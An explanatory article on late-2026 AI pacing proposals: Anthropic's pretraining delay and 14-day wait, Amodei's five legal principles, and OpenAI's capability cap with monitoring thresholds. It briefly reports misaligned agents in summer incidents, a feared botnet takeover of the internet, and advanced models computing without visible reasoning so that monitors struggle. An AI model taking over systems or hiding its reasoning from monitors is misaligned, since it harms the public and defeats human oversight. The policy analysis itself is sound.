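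| By late November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training | Giving researchers time to study the model | Studying the model | Safety, alignment and security research |

Brockman described the sprint in an interview reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI has said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

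Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, while it waits to begin pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. It is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few employees can access. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is replacing outside software with its own.

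### Why Amodei changed his mind

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out his reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The summer's incidents also worried him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the incidents, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

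He doesn't want to halt training. By "pacing" he means that developers take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. He proposes three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company does what it claims, somewhat like the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once.
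2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time, because nobody could have used the extra months well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to improve alignment.

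This option-value argument is persuasive about laboratory research and fits Bostrom's advice to pause late, but it is less persuasive about government. It takes years to train inspectors, write laws and negotiate agreements with China, and people could have started in 2023 with the models they had then. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei himself now says passing laws takes time while AI advances very quickly, so he wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

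### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with proposals for an American law. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead in AI, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely.

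Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the five principles he wants in the law, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before selling it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
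- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block a model that passed a set level of capability without a matching improvement in safety.

The fourth principle, the speed limit, applies to full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei says that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps the process from running away and gives people time to study each model before it helps build another.

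A fixed wait does little when models take a long time to build and a great deal when they don't. Suppose that work on each new model begins only when the wait for the last one has ended. The number of generations a company can produce in a year is then:

| Time needed to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
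| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would barely slow a company that needs six months for each model. But if AI could build its own successor in a day, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year instead of 365. This makes such a safety rule attractive, since it would cause little delay if self-improvement never became rapid.

The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests. A company could keep working with its previous model during the wait, and the law wouldn't limit how much better each generation was than the last. A company could also train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none was capable enough to trigger the wait. Safety work is exempt, but research on how a model learns can serve both safety and capability, so somebody has to decide what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*,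 a sceptical blog post by a software developer, objects that Anthropic makes this decision itself.

The fifth principle resembles Carlsmith's idea of a standard that developers must meet again at each level. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power, but he proposes no figures. MIRI's draft treaty limits computation instead because a model's abilities are hard to predict. For the same reason, a regulator who wanted to block training might have to test the model repeatedly while it was still learning.

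### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed a different limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They believe people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it went far beyond human understanding, so they want to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, and society would decide how far AI may go.

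They also want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This proposal built on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor what a model was doing. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Researchers now read the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a problem, but Brockman expects advanced models to do more of their computation without writing it down.

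To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using a model's perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

For example, a model that gives three successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Models that predict text better have lower perplexity.

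The measure is simple and hard to dispute inside one company, but it has problems as a legal or industry standard. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the figures with its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

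In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since a rule that stopped developers until they could monitor their models might stop them for a long time. But OpenAI hasn't said who would enforce the limits or how far AI may surpass people, so the proposal doesn't forbid anything yet.

Amodei's wait would limit how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's cap would limit how capable it can become. Even with the wait, four generations a year could leave people far behind within a few years if there were no cap. Companies could also race each other up to the cap if there were no wait. A law could include both, and both proposals already have some form of safety standard that rises with capability.

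The OpenAI proposal also conflicts with the end of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which governments give aligned AIs final control over nuclear weapons. Altman and Brockman say they strongly disagree with a gradual handover of control.

### What the pauses achieved

There was little sign of a slowdown in model releases that autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that OpenAI also continued to release frontier models, and that both companies said they meant to moderate the pace of this work, not stop it.

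A delay in pretraining affects later models, so its effects may appear in 2027. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a good guide to how much the delay might hurt Anthropic, but a poor guide to how much time everyone else gains. Suppose that three companies are equally likely to be the first to build some dangerous system. If one of them starts six weeks late, this delays the first such system only if that company would otherwise have built it, so the average delay is at most two weeks. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continue, and will make up some of the lost time.

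The stronger justification is that Anthropic's next model might be safer. By the earlier break-even rule, a six-week worldwide delay in superintelligence would need to lower a 30% chance of disaster by only about 0.06 percentage points to save lives on average.

The published results don't show whether it has. Anthropic's figure of eighteen thousand repaired flaws depends on how the company counts them, and one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of small ones. Repairing flaws makes Anthropic's systems harder to break into but doesn't necessarily make its models behave better. OpenAI's perplexity figures measure capability. Neither company's figures show whether a more capable model will do what its developers intend, which is the most important question for the next training run.

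Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. The one piece of independent support is a legal filing from 26 October, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, in which the company told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. Companies can get into serious trouble for false statements in such filings, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed something in its schedule.

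Embedded evaluators could check the dates and the 14-day wait if they had the access Amodei described. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also fears that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. By his account, Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for a California law and works from another.

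Amodei had admitted in September that a company's own reports have this weakness. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) points to his remark that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### The case against voluntary slowdowns

Many critics suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after it had raised $81.3 billion. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, and the shares rose by several per cent that day. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost, though it concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Announcing a delay may also be good advertising for a company that markets itself as the careful one. The October filing counts somewhat against this suspicion, because Anthropic listed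 the delay there as a business risk, which was unlikely to attract customers.

Amodei argues that companies' self-interest can help spread responsible practices. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to mention this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to accept embedded evaluators fits his account. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic can lead such a "race to the top" only by also racing towards superintelligence, which makes others speed up too. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

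Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Amodei's proposed law would keep some power away from a single federal agency by exempting smaller companies, letting states impose stricter rules and leaving companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. These provisions wouldn't help a small company that grew large enough to compete with Anthropic and then had to meet standards Anthropic had helped to write.

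American competition law is an obstacle to agreements between companies. It generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, since cartels do this to raise prices, and a court might struggle to tell a safety pause from a cartel. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid this problem because it wouldn't require them to agree. That is a good reason to prefer legislation, but the problem remains until a law passes. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a bill, though Trump could veto it.

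Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese government wasn't persuaded either, and the state newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei invited some of this suspicion by wanting to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips.

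Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait set American companies back a full three months and Chinese companies ignored the rule, the lead would disappear after two to four generations of models. The waits would probably set American companies back less than that, because they could keep using their older models. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. He wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, since Amodei's other reasons for opposing one are unrelated to China.

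Others think the pauses are too short. Anthropic would have to repeat its six-week delay almost nine times to gain one of the two extra years that Amodei wants. Musk, who endorsed the September essay, doubted that research would slow down and thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Anthropic had done this earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. That delay was much longer than six weeks, but the company could still use the model to develop the next one.

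Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, and agrees that they can't replace a law, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have each already slowed down alone, at least briefly, so a company will apparently accept some disadvantage without a promise from its rivals. Axios had described the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none could risk slowing down alone.

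It is unclear how much the companies gave up by pausing, because much of the work also helped them. Securing models against theft, for example, protects a developer's most valuable property. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay that mostly benefited others. OpenAI complains that it makes these decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards, a problem that evaluators with real access could reduce.

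### What was still in force in December

In early December 2026, Anthropic was still delaying pretraining, holding back the release of some newer models and trialling the 14-day wait. OpenAI wrote about its September pause in the past tense, which suggests the pause had ended, though it isn't clear exactly when training resumed.

Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January, and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work hasn't made enough progress. This is an exit condition of a sort, but Anthropic alone decides whether the work has met it. The company could make the condition much easier to trust by publishing the tests the work must pass and letting its embedded evaluators report the results before training starts.
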